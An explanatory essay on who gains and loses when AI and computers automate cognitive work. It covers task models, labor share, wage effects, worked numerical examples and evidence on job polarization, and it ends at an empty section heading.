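# Who gains and who loses if AI automates cognitive tasks

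## What does it mean to automate a cognitive task, and how are gains and losses counted?

Cognitive automation is the use of machines to do work that people do mainly with their minds, such as adding up accounts or drafting a contract. Computers took over much of the arithmetic and record-keeping in offices during the last decades of the twentieth century. Since about 2022, artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from very large collections of text and images have extended automation to writing, programming and scientific research. As a result, some workers earn more and others lose their jobs, customers pay less for certain services, and part of the money that employers used to spend on wages goes to the owners of the machines.

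Who counts as a winner depends largely on what one measures. An occupation can employ fewer people while its pay rises, and a country's wages can grow while workers' share of national income falls. It therefore helps to specify what a machine takes over when it automates a task, and which quantities can then rise or fall for a person.

### One occupation, taken apart

A task is a unit of work that produces something of value, such as a reconciled bank statement or an answered telephone call. The International Labour Organization's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks closely resemble one another. Bookkeeping is an occupation, and one bookkeeper's post at a plumbing firm is a job. It is hard to predict who will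 be hurt by automation, largely because machines take over tasks while employers hire and dismiss people for jobs.

The US Labor Department keeps a public database of what people do at work. Its entry for bookkeepers, O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, lists 28 tasks. About 1.6 million Americans worked in the occupation in 2024, and the median wage in 2025 was $24.36 an hour. A standard way of sorting such tasks comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, who drew two lines. One separates cognitive tasks, which process information, from manual tasks, which handle physical things. The other separates routine tasks, which follow explicit rules that a conventional computer program can carry out, from non-routine tasks, for which nobody can write the rules down completely. Some of the bookkeeper's tasks fall roughly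 like this:

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Totalling debits and credits; calculating interest charges; transferring entries from journals to the ledger | Finding out why two records disagree; answering a customer's question about an account |
| Manual | Feeding documents through a copy machine | Taking in cash and checks at the counter and getting them to the bank |

A single task can have both routine and non-routine parts. Matching an order form with an invoice is routine if both are typed. If the customer scrawled the order by hand, part of the task was non-routine in 2003, because nobody could state the rules by which a person reads bad handwriting. Autor and colleagues took this idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". They wrote that computers had already replaced much of the calculating that bookkeepers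 did, while tasks that demanded flexibility or complex communication did "not (yet)" lend themselves to computerization. The "yet" was justified, because the boundary they described was a limit of conventional programs, which need a programmer who can state the rule. Current AI systems learn the pattern from examples.

AI can now do some expert cognitive work at a tiny fraction of an expert's cost, but it still gets wrong some questions that most adults find easy. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The full set cost $116.28, or $2.33 per calculation, which is less than a bookkeeper on the median wage earns in six minutes. Several of its apparent mistakes were errors in the experts' own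 solutions. The problems were well posed and could be solved with known techniques. In the physicists' experience, which they could not quantify, agents are still poor at choosing worthwhile problems or changing direction when stuck. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each. Across all 18 models, misread images accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Human raters got 90.8 percent right on the subset of prompts they tried. Some model had already failed each prompt, so error rates in ordinary office work are probably lower. But the 85.8 percent figure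 is the relevant one for a firm that wants thousands of invoices posted with nobody checking, because it needs the same right answer every time.

### Who does the task, and who receives the money

Economists call a task automated when a machine or program takes it over from a person. Augmentation is when a tool makes a person more productive at a task they still do. *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) treats the two as separate kinds of technological change, with different effects on the demand for labor, and distinguishes both from the creation of new tasks.

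All of these effects can occur in one bookkeeper's office, sometimes through one product. Software that posts invoices automates the posting. If it can also pull up every payment to a supplier in a second, it augments the bookkeeper when she investigates a discrepancy. Checking the software's postings for odd errors is a new task. Software can also simplify a task, which means lowering the skill it requires. A payroll program that guides an untrained shop assistant through the tax forms helps the assistant but may hurt the bookkeeper. An occupation's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI can do or speed up, is therefore not enough to tell whether the people in it gain or lose.

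A count of automated tasks also doesn't show how much working time they took. Suppose software takes over 14 of the 28 tasks on the O*NET list. The firm may need far fewer bookkeepers if those tasks filled 30 hours of a 40-hour week, but almost as many as before if they filled only five.

When software does the posting, instead of paying a wage, the firm pays for a product that relies on capital. Capital is the machines, buildings, programs and other lasting assets used in production, and its owners receive profit, interest or rent. For AI, the most important form of capital is compute, the computing capacity that models run on, which in practice means chips in data centers. The $116.28 for the physics problems was a payment for an AI service, though part of such payments becomes wages for the people who build the models and keep the data centers running.

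The total of these payments across a country determines its labor share, the fraction of national income that workers receive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, calculates it by dividing workers' compensation by output over the same period. According to *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* (2026), by the Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington, compensation came to 50.4 cents of every dollar of US gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026, made up of 41.5 cents in wages and salaries and 8.9 cents in benefits. The Tax Foundation warns against attributing all of the other 49.6 cents to capital, because that remainder also includes some taxes, an allowance for equipment wearing out, and the earnings of the self-employed, which are partly pay for their own labor. The Bureau's series uses different definitions and puts the labor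 share at 53 percent for the same quarter, so a fall of two or three points is meaningful only if both figures come from the same series.

### Five measures of gain and loss

The labor share is one of five measures of whether automation leaves people better or worse off, and the only one that describes an economy instead of a person. The simplest of the others is employment, meaning whether someone has paid work and for how many hours. An occupation can lose employment without dismissals if employers stop replacing workers who retire. The loss then falls on people who would otherwise have been hired. A shrinking occupation can also keep hiring. In the projections on O*NET OnLine, the number of bookkeeping clerks falls between 2024 and 2034, but there are still 170,000 openings because employers replace some of the clerks who leave.

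A real wage is pay adjusted for prices. If a bookkeeper's salary falls by 2 percent while the things she buys get 5 percent cheaper, her real wage rises by about 3 percent. Her relative wage is her pay compared with other people's. It matters to people who care about fairness or status, and to anyone bidding against better-paid neighbors for a house, because cheaper software doesn't increase the supply of land near the city center. To compare wages across a whole workforce, economists often use the 90–10 ratio, which is the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th. Wealth is what a person owns minus what they owe, and it can grow with the stock market even if their pay doesn't change.

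The same person can gain on one measure and lose on another. In an invented economy of 100 workers, ten are bookkeepers, and all sums are in constant prices. A program takes over most of the posting and reconciling. Four bookkeepers lose their jobs and have not yet found others. Anna is one of the six who stay.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in work | 100 | 96 |
| Bookkeepers in work | 10 | 6 |
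| Anna's real wage | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Average real wage of those in work | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| Anna's wage relative to the average | 83% | 79% |
| Total income of the economy | $10.0 million | $13.0 million |
| Labor share | 60% | 52% |
| Anna's savings in a share fund | $20,000 | $26,000 |

Anna has kept her job and has a higher real wage and more savings, but she has slipped relative to other workers, and workers as a group now receive a smaller share of total income. Their combined pay rose 12 percent, from $6.0 million to $6.72 million, while the income of the owners of capital rose 57 percent, from $4.0 million to $6.28 million. Now suppose that Ben, one of the four who lost their jobs, had inherited $400,000 in the same fund. His shares are now worth $520,000. Judged by employment, he is a clear loser, but his one-time gain of $120,000 is more than two years of his old salary.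 Most workers who lose their jobs have no such inheritance, which is one reason to ask who owns the capital as well as how much of the income goes to it.

Pay and employment have moved in opposite directions for real bookkeepers. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compared US census data for 1980 and 2018, a period in which computers took over routine work in many offices. The number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. (O*NET's figure of 1.6 million comes from a different source, so it does not show a recovery since 2018.) The opposite happened to stock and inventory clerks, who also did a lot of routine work. Their employment rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the skill that the remaining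 tasks require. Accounting clerks therefore appear to have fared better under automation than stock clerks when gains are measured by pay, but worse when they are measured by the number of jobs.

People also gain as customers. Suppose automation cuts the price of bookkeeping from $500 a month to $200. A café that paid the old price saves $300 a month. A market trader who was willing to pay only up to $350 now buys the service and is better off by $150. Economists call the sum of such gains consumer surplus, and the trader's part is easy to miss in income statistics. The size of the gain depends on competition. If one company sells the only program that works, it can hold the price at $490, so the café saves only $10 and nearly all of the cost saving becomes profit. For people with jobs, real wages already account for lower prices, so adding the customer gain to a rise in real wages would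 count it twice. For people with no wage, such as pensioners or unemployed bookkeepers, cheaper goods and services may be the only gain.

### The transition and the long run

The answer also depends on when one measures the gains and losses. During the transition, people cannot quickly change their skills, and they often have a mortgage that they took on when those skills paid better. In the long run, they can retrain, young people can choose other trades, and firms can reorganize around AI.

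The model that Autor and colleagues built in 2003 assumes that workers move freely to whichever tasks pay them best. If workers could not leave the tasks they already do, they note, cheaper computers would have the same effect on the productivity of each task, but nobody would change jobs in response. Real workers are somewhere in between. Over a few months they are closer to being stuck in their current tasks, and over a few decades they are closer to moving freely. Much of that longer-term movement happens as older workers retire and younger ones train for different work, even if hardly anyone switches career in midlife.

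If AI automates bookkeeping, a 50-year-old bookkeeper whose best alternative job pays $10,000 a year less will have lost $150,000 by age 65, before interest. A 20-year-old who would have trained as a bookkeeper but becomes a physiotherapist instead may lose nothing. Ordinary wealth statistics miss the older worker's loss because they do not include the market value of skills.

For the same reason, the averages for accounting clerks are a poor guide to what happened to the people who were clerks when the computers arrived. Someone who was 30 in 1980 was 68 in 2018. The higher pay went to whoever held the remaining jobs in 2018, not to a clerk who lost her job in 1990.

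The long run may not favor workers by every measure, either. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as compute being able to do all economically valuable work. As compute expands, wages settle at the value of the compute needed to reproduce people's work, and labor's share of income goes to zero because output grows much faster than pay. Yet total wages never end up below their level before AGI, according to the summary of this result in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026).

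## How does automating a task change wages?

Today's AI does some valuable tasks and leaves the rest to people. Economists describe this division of work with task models, and many of the recent ones build on the work of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Their paper *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) models an economy in which machines take over old tasks while people move into new ones. Their *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) gives a simpler version and applies it to American data.

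### The boundary between people and machines

To produce a shirt, a firm has to design it, spin the yarn, weave and dye the cloth, keep the accounts and sell the result. In the model, the firm gives each task to labor or capital, whichever costs less per unit of work. A clerk who earns $24 an hour and checks 12 invoices an hour costs $2 per invoice. A program that costs $60 an hour to run and checks 100 invoices an hour costs 60 cents per invoice, so the firm gives the task to the program.

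The tasks can be arranged in a row, starting with those where machines do best relative to people. Capital does every task up to a boundary, which Acemoglu and Restrepo label I, and people do the rest, up to the end of the row, N. The row always has length one. When engineers find a way to automate one more task, I moves up and people do a smaller part of the row. When firms come up with a new task that needs people, N moves up, an old task drops out at the machines' end, and people do a larger part. If every task takes the same fixed share of spending, the labor share is N − I.

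Automating a task has two opposite effects on the demand for labor. Employers stop paying people to do the task, which economists call the displacement effect. But the product also becomes cheaper to make, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings on other things, and firms need people for the parts of that extra production that machines can't do. This is the productivity effect, and its size depends on how much money the machine saves.

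New tasks raise the demand for labor both by making the economy more productive and by giving people more work to do. Software took over a lot of clerical work, but it also created jobs in app development and computer security. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations where job titles or tasks changed. When a machine gets better at a task that machines already do, workers get the productivity effect without being displaced.

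These forces combined when American farming was mechanized. Between about 1850 and 1870, horse-powered reapers and harvesters helped cut labor's share of farm income from 33 to 17 percent. Yet total demand for labor rose. Production shifted toward industry, which paid out far more of its income in wages, and new factory jobs raised industry's labor share from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890.

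Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement lowered US labor demand by 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement sped up to 0.70 percent a year and the contribution of new tasks fell to 0.35 percent. Productivity also grew more slowly, and growth in total pay per head dropped from 2.5 to 1.33 percent a year. These estimates are indirect, because they inferred displacement from falls in an industry's labor share that the prices of labor and capital could not explain. A fall caused by weaker unions or less competition would also be counted as automation.

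### The wage as a share of output

Dividing total pay and total output by the number of workers turns the definition of the labor share into an identity that Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, use to estimate which labor share would give the highest wage:

wage = labor share × output per worker

If each worker produces $100,000 a year and the labor share is 60 percent, the average wage is $60,000. Suppose automation lowers the labor share to 50 percent. Output per worker then has to rise 20 percent, to $120,000, to keep the average wage at $60,000. If output per worker rises 30 percent instead, the average wage rises to $65,000, even though workers receive a smaller fraction of what they help produce.

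The identity is true by definition, so it cannot predict whether output will rise enough. That depends mostly on how the supply of capital changes.

### Why plentiful capital protects the average wage

In the most favorable case for workers, everyone has the same skills, firms compete, and investors supply any amount of capital at a fixed price. Production has constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs give twice the output. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, argued that under plausible assumptions new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers. For this simplest case they have a short proof, which appears in the working paper by Caselli and Manning (2017). Leaving out intermediate goods such as raw materials, workers receive whatever is left after firms have paid for their capital:

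wL = F(K, L, θ) − RK

Here w is the wage, L the number of workers, K the amount of capital, R the yearly price of using one unit of it, and F the output that these inputs yield with technology θ. Better technology changes the wage as follows:

L × dw/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂K − R) × dK/dθ

The first term on the right is the extra output from the same workers and machines, which is positive because otherwise the technology would not be better. The second term, the effect of adding machines, is zero because firms already add machines until the last one earns exactly what it costs. So the wage has to rise.

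The same argument works without calculus. At the old wage, a firm with the new machine makes an extra profit. Other firms copy it, and they all bid up wages until the profit is gone. Owners of capital can't take the gain, because any owner who charges more than R loses customers to another owner.

The guarantee is weaker when there are many kinds of workers. Caselli and Manning show that at least one kind must gain, and that the average wage rises as long as machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. If people can freely choose their occupation at the start of their careers, all of them gain. But these results compare two settled economies, one with the old technology and one with the new, so they leave out losses during the transition, such as those of a 50-year-old bookkeeper who has to take a worse job.

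### When capital is scarce

The proof breaks down if better technology drives up the price of capital. Workers then get the extra output minus the increase in what firms pay for the capital they use:

L × dw/dθ = ∂F/∂θ − K × dR/dθ

A hypothetical economy shows how much this matters. It has 100 tasks, each of which takes 1 percent of spending. People do 60 and machines do 40. A new technology then lets machines do ten more, at a cost 40 percent below that of people at the old prices. The table shows the result in two cases, one where capital is available at a fixed price and one where its quantity is fixed. The last column also holds the quantity fixed, but the machines are 90 percent cheaper than people instead of 40 percent.

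| | Before | Fixed price of capital, 40% saving | Fixed amount of capital, 40% saving | Fixed amount of capital, 90% saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Amount of capital | 100 | 166 | 100 | 100 |
| Price of capital | 100 | 100 | 129 | 154 |
| Output per worker | 100 | 133 | 103 | 123 |
| Wage | 100 | 111 | 86 | 103 |

When capital has a fixed price, investors increase the stock of machines by two-thirds. Output per worker rises by 33 percent, well over the 20 percent needed under the identity to keep the wage from falling, and the wage rises by 11 percent. When the stock can't grow, firms spread the same machines over 50 tasks instead of 40. Output barely increases, and the wage falls by 14 percent while the owners of the machines earn 29 percent more on each one. With the same fixed stock, the wage rises only if the saving exceeds about 87 percent, as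 it does with the far better technology in the last column.

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for those that are just good enough for firms to adopt but save little money. These technologies displace as many people as more productive ones would, but add much less output to offset the loss. One of their examples is automated customer service, which replaced human agents but is generally considered poor by customers. The saving also depends on the wages of the workers replaced. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that automation may have been better for workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States because middle-aged production workers were scarce there, so each machine replaced more expensive labor.

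In Caselli and Manning's simplest case, so-so automation does not harm the average worker. If the new machines in the example saved only 5 percent and capital had a fixed price, the wage would still rise by 1 percent, because investors would supply enough machines to raise output by 21 percent. The optimistic and pessimistic models therefore disagree largely about the supply of capital. The number of data centers is nearly fixed over a few months, but investors can build many more over a decade or two. Caselli and Manning note that scarcity could last if robots needed some rare earth, in which case the gains might go to whoever owned the deposits. Wages could also fall if new technology let firms raise their markups.

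Acemoglu (2025) notes that more capital often leads firms to adopt more capital-intensive techniques, which can hurt workers. In the example, the effect on workers depends on whether investors pay for more machines in the 50 tasks that machines already do or for machines that take over ten more tasks.

### Workers who resemble the machine

Automation can lower the wages of people who are good at the same things as the machine, even if the average wage rises. In *Automation and Polarization*, Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) model workers who differ in skill and tasks that differ in complexity. Machines often take over tasks of middling complexity first, because people do the simplest tasks for wages so low that a machine would save little, and machines can't yet do the most complex ones. Real wages then fall for workers whose strengths are close enough to the machine's. The average wage still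 rises, because the model assumes that capital has a constant cost.

In this model, the worst losses come early, when machines are only slightly cheaper than people and the productivity effect is small. As machines get cheaper, firms save more on every task they have already automated, and eventually the wages of all groups can rise. At some point, however, automation also spreads from the middle of the range to the bottom, and then the least skilled workers lose most. A high minimum wage makes this spread more likely, because firms then save more by replacing those workers.

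Acemoglu and Loebbing also simulated AI, using a model fitted to American wages in 1980 and to the estimated effects of automation since then. They assumed that AI lets machines do more tasks but doesn't make them better at the tasks they already did. In the simulation, this raised inequality more than an across-the-board fall in the cost of capital, which also makes existing machines more productive. The assumption probably makes AI look worse for low-paid workers than it should, because AI also gets cheaper at tasks it has already taken over.

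Automation can also lower the wages of people whose tasks it doesn't affect, because displaced workers need other jobs. Suppose that 60 bookkeepers lose jobs that paid $50,000 a year and all become receptionists in a town that already has 600 receptionists, each earning $36,000. Employers take on the extra 10 percent only after cutting the wage by 5 percent, to $34,200. The bookkeepers lose a total of $948,000 a year. The original receptionists lose $1.08 million a year, although none of their tasks were automated. Employers and their customers gain that $1.08 million, so it is a transfer rather than a net loss.

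These spillovers, which economists call ripple effects, spread the losses to more workers but make them smaller for the people hit first. A bookkeeper who couldn't do any other work would have to compete for the few remaining bookkeeping jobs and might accept far less than a receptionist's pay.

### Jobs that paid more than the next best one

Some jobs pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere, and economists call the excess a rent. Rents can arise because a union negotiated higher pay, because licensing rules limit who can do the work, or because the employer pays extra so that people try hard to keep the job. Extra pay for a rare skill or for dangerous work is not a rent, because other employers would pay it too.

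A firm has more reason to automate jobs that pay workers a rent, because it saves the rent along with the rest of the wage. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour, could produce and earn $22 in her next best job, and a machine can do the work for $27. If the firm replaces her, it saves $3 an hour and she loses $8. The machine costs $27 an hour but frees labor that produces only $22 elsewhere, so total output net of the machine's cost falls by $5.

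Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, add this loss to the task model. Without ripple effects, the change in a group's average wage is:

(1/λ) × growth of output − (1/λ) × δ − (μ − 1) × δ

The first term is the productivity effect, the second is the displacement effect, and the last is the loss of rents. δ is the fraction of the group's work that machines take over, λ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and μ is pay in the automated jobs divided by the group's average pay, after allowing for differences in skill. If λ is 0.5 and output grows by 2 percent, the wage of a group that loses no tasks rises by 4 percent. If a group loses 5 percent of its work, and the lost jobs paid 35 percent more than the group's average, its wage changes by 4 − 10 − 1.75, a fall of nearly 8 percent.

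The 35 percent is their estimate for the United States between 1980 and 2016. They measured rents in several ways, such as pay differences between industries for similar workers, the drop in pay after job loss, and how rarely people quit. Lost rents account for about one-fifth of the relative wage decline in the groups that automation hit. These losses also stay with the displaced group. When bookkeepers can earn less elsewhere, they become cheaper to hire and can take over tasks from other workers, but losing a premium on top of what they could earn elsewhere does not have this effect.

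They also find that automation's cost savings raised productivity by 3 percent over those 36 years, and that the inefficient loss of high-rent jobs canceled 60 to 90 percent of the gain. This result depends on pay premiums not shrinking when a machine becomes available. If the clerk could offer to work for $26, the firm would keep her and the economy would avoid the waste, though she would still lose half of her premium. In the data, workers moved out of high-rent jobs, and more so in groups exposed to automation, which suggests that such bargains were too rare to save the jobs.

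### How large is the productivity effect?

The best-known attempt to put a number on AI's productivity effect comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It relies on Hulten's theorem, a result about small improvements in competitive economies. If a task accounts for 1 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy as a whole becomes about 0.1 percent more productive. *AI Economics* (2026) writes the calculation as a product of four numbers:

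productivity gain ≈ share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth doing with AI × labor share × saving in labor costs

Acemoglu estimates that AI could affect 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by pay, and that using it would be profitable in 23 percent of those within ten years. Together, these figures imply that AI would be used in 4.6 percent of all tasks. He puts the saving on labor costs in those tasks at 27 percent. Labor accounts for 53.5 percent of their total cost, and AI doesn't reduce other costs such as office space and electricity, so the average overall saving is 14.4 percent. Applied to 4.6 percent of tasks, that saving would raise productivity by 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

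This forecast uses 2024 assumptions. The 23 percent came from a study of which computer-vision tasks firms could profitably automate within a decade. The 27 percent was the average from two experiments in which people wrote documents or answered customers with help from early chatbots. For work like the physics calculations that Chandra and colleagues gave to AI agents, 27 percent is far too low, even if someone has to be paid to check the answers.

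*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the formula ignores AI's effect on research, which could raise the growth rate of productivity. An estimate based on one-time savings on existing tasks would miss most of that gain.

The inputs are multiplied together, so moderate changes to each have a large combined effect. The second column of figures below doubles all of Acemoglu's inputs except the labor share, and the third uses much higher values, but neither is a forecast.

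| | Acemoglu's inputs | Doubled | Much higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can do | 19.9% | 39.8% | 60% |
| Share of those worth doing with AI | 23% | 46% | 80% |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 54% | 80% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 5.3% | 20.5% |
| Rise in average wage if capital has a fixed price | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38% |
| Rise in output per worker needed to keep the average wage level | 4.8% | 22% | 92% |

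Doubling three inputs makes the gain eight times as large. The much higher inputs give productivity growth of about 1.9 percent a year, but this estimate relies on Hulten's theorem, which is only reliable for small changes. If the economy needs the non-automated tasks just as much as before, spending shifts toward them, and further savings on the automated tasks add less to productivity.

The last two rows assume that AI takes over the affected tasks entirely, and the bottom row also assumes that each task keeps its share of spending. With the highest inputs, people lose 48 percent of their tasks and the labor share falls from 53.5 percent to about 28 percent. Output per worker then has to nearly double to keep the average wage from falling. The productivity gain provides only about a fifth of that increase, and the rest has to come from additional capital. The average wage rises by more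 than a third if investors can build enough data centers without driving up the price of compute, but it could fall if they can't.

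## What did computers do to the distribution of jobs and pay?

Computers provide several decades of evidence on what happens when machines take over cognitive work. The real price of computing power fell more than a trillion-fold, and firms used computers for work that clerks, cashiers and telephone operators had done by hand. From the late 1970s, the pay gap between American college graduates and other workers also widened. The usual explanation, that technology favored skilled workers, described this pattern but did not explain what computers did that made graduates more valuable.

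In 2003, Autor and colleagues proposed a model in which computers are perfect substitutes for people in routine tasks, so nobody can earn more for routine work than it costs to have a computer do the same amount. As computers get cheaper, people leave routine tasks, computers take their place, and firms use more routine work in total. This makes non-routine work more productive. For example, a lawyer with a complete search of the literature does better legal research, and a manager with up-to-date market figures makes better decisions. Better-educated people tend to have an advantage in non-routine work, so demand for them rises.

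### Which tasks people stopped doing

To test the model, the three economists looked up what people did at work before computers arrived in the US Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a forerunner of O*NET. Government examiners had visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics. The economists chose five of these characteristics to represent different kinds of tasks. They measured routine cognitive work, for example, by the rating of whether a job required people to keep to set limits and standards.

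They then matched the ratings to records of American workers from 1960 to 1998, and ranked each job by where it would have stood among the jobs of 1960. The average rank in 1960 was therefore 50. Once computers spread, the averages moved as the model predicts:

| Kind of task | Change in average rank, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|
| Non-routine interactive, such as directing and planning | +11.5 |
| Non-routine analytic, such as mathematical reasoning | +6.8 |
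| Routine manual | −4.3 |
| Routine cognitive | −8.7 |

Both kinds of routine work grew in the 1960s. The industries that did the most routine work in 1960 later bought the most computers. An industry whose share of routine work was ten percentage points higher than another's had a share of workers using computers about 13 percentage points higher by 1997. Industries that computerized faster also moved away from routine work faster in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, but not in the 1960s.

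As graduates replaced clerks, the work of people with only a high school education also became less routine, and the tasks within some occupations changed. The government's career handbook for 1976 described secretaries as people who type, take shorthand and deal with callers. By 2000, they were training new staff and doing research on the internet. Autor and colleagues estimate that the shift in tasks explains 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and that changes within occupations account for almost half of this effect.

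The evidence is clearer about the direction of the effect than its size. Differences in routine work in 1960 explain only a tenth of the variation in computer use across industries. The results also depend partly on the choice of ratings. With a broader mix, the link between computers and the decline of routine cognitive work is statistically significant only in the 1990s.

### More jobs at the top and bottom

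If computers replace routine work, their effect on the distribution of jobs depends on where routine jobs fall on the wage scale. *Lousy and Lovely Jobs* (Goos and Manning, 2004) found in American data that 63 percent of workers in the middle third of the wage scale were in jobs with above-average amounts of routine cognitive work, more than in the top or bottom third. Non-routine cognitive work was concentrated at the top, and non-routine manual work, such as filling shelves, at the bottom. A bookkeeper needs more training than a shelf filler, but it was much easier to write a program that adds up accounts than to build a machine that picks up a jar and puts it in the right place.

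They therefore expected job polarization, in which employment grows in the best-paid and worst-paid jobs relative to those in between. To test this in Britain, they ranked about 370 occupations by their median wage in the 1970s and followed employment until 1999. The top fifth of jobs grew strongly, the bottom tenth grew less, and the middle shrank. The pattern also appears for men and women separately, and when employment is measured in hours instead of people. Three of the ten fastest-growing occupations were low-paid: care assistants, educational assistants and hospital ward assistants.

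*The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market* (Autor, Katz and Kearney, 2006) ranked occupations by the average schooling of their workers in 1980. During the 1980s, occupations with more educated workers tended to grow faster. During the 1990s, high-skill jobs grew fastest, low-skill jobs grew modestly, and middle-skill jobs did worst.

Goos, Manning and Anna Salomons later found job polarization across 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. That spread makes a purely national cause, such as an American or British law, less plausible as the main reason for the shrinking middle. *Looking through the hourglass* (2015), a review by the British think tank Resolution Foundation, reports that the polarization was largely explained by how routine jobs were.

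### Did pay polarize too?

Wage polarization means that pay at the top and bottom rises relative to pay in the middle. Job polarization can happen without it, as in Britain, where Goos and Manning found that pay in the growing low-wage jobs fell relative to pay in the shrinking middle-wage jobs. This is a puzzle for the theory, because if demand for care assistants rises while demand for clerks falls, care assistants' pay should rise relative to clerks' pay.

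The changing mix of jobs made British pay more unequal. Goos and Manning calculated what would have happened to wages between 1976 and 1995 if only the number of people in each job had changed. These shifts in employment account for 33 percent of the widening gap between the median wage and the wage at the 10th percentile, and 54 percent of the widening gap between the 90th percentile and the median. Adding the changes in each job's median pay raises these figures to 51 and 79 percent.

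American wages followed the theory more closely, but only for a while. The 90–10 ratio rose by about 23 percent between 1979 and 1987, as both halves of the wage scale spread out. After 1987 the top kept pulling away from the middle, but the gap between the middle and the bottom had narrowed by about 4 percent by 2004.

Autor, Katz and Kearney attribute the change of direction to two opposite effects that computers have on low-paid manual workers. Suppose that cheaper bookkeeping and stock control let a hotel chain open more hotels, which by itself would raise cleaners' wages by 4 percent. Displaced clerks also take cleaning jobs, so the number of cleaners grows by a fifth. If every 10 percent increase in their number lowers the wage by about 5 percent, cleaners end up earning about 5 percent less than before. But once computers do all the routine work, no clerks are left to displace, and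 cheaper computers only raise the demand for cleaners. Pay at the bottom should therefore fall at first and rise later.

David Autor and David Dorn (2013) looked for these effects across local labor markets between 1980 and 2005. Places that had specialized in routine work adopted more computers, and more of their low-skilled workers moved into service jobs such as cleaning and food preparation. Pay in these places grew at both ends of the wage scale.

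Lawrence Mishel, John Schmitt and Heidi Shierholz made a detailed case against this account in EPI's *Don’t Blame the Robots*, a working paper from the Economic Policy Institute, a research group in Washington. They object that such a long period hides what happened within it. Almost all the wage growth in service jobs came in the late 1990s, when these jobs' share of employment was flat. The share grew mostly in the 2000s, when their wages were falling. Taken by decade, the American record looks like this:

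| | Where employment shares grew | Pay at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | Mostly at the top in census data; at the top and bottom in the Current Population Survey | Fell |
| 1990s | At the top and bottom relative to the middle | Rose relative to the middle |
| 2000s | At the bottom only | Fell |

Only the 1990s clearly fit the prediction that both jobs and pay should polarize. The drop in pay at the bottom in the 2000s also fits poorly with the two-phase explanation, in which that pay should keep rising once it has started to rise.

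The timing fits the computer explanation imperfectly in another way. According to EPI, middle-wage occupations have been shrinking since at least 1950, both in decades when wage inequality fell and in decades when it rose. Routine work was still growing in the 1960s by Autor, Levy and Murnane's measure, so something other than computers replacing routine work must have reduced middle-wage employment at first. If that cause continued after computers arrived, as it may have, part of the later decline would have happened without them.

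Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn question whether American employment polarized. They grouped workers by their own inflation-adjusted hourly wage rather than their occupation's typical wage. They found that the share of workers earning middle wages has fallen since 1973, but the share earning low wages has also fallen slightly, while the share earning high wages has grown. They attribute the apparent growth of low-wage occupations before 2002 to changes in how statisticians classified jobs. Their method measures something somewhat different, because a care assistant whose real pay rises enough moves up a group without changing jobs. Still, their findings are evidence against the idea that computers pushed a growing share of Americans into badly paid work.

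Some economists instead blame the inequality of the 1980s mainly on the falling real value of the minimum wage. In *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Autor, Katz and Kearney tested this with data from 1963 to 2005 and found limited support. The falling minimum wage can help explain why the bottom fell behind the middle until 1987, but not why the top kept pulling away for 25 years. A lower minimum wage should also have encouraged employers to hire more low-wage workers, but relative employment in low-wage jobs fell in their census data.

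The most damaging objection may be that American occupations whose share of employment grew did not generally see their pay rise, though the two should move together if demand for certain tasks drives both. Autor, Katz and Kearney's model offers a partial explanation. When routine work pays less, the people who are worst at it leave first, so the average pay of those who remain can rise even though each of them earns less than before. Autor and Thompson's comparison of bookkeepers and stock clerks suggests another reason, which is that automation can remove either the easy or the difficult part of a job. Both explanations are plausible, but they also mean that an occupation's average pay is a poor test of the theory.

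### Following workers instead of occupations

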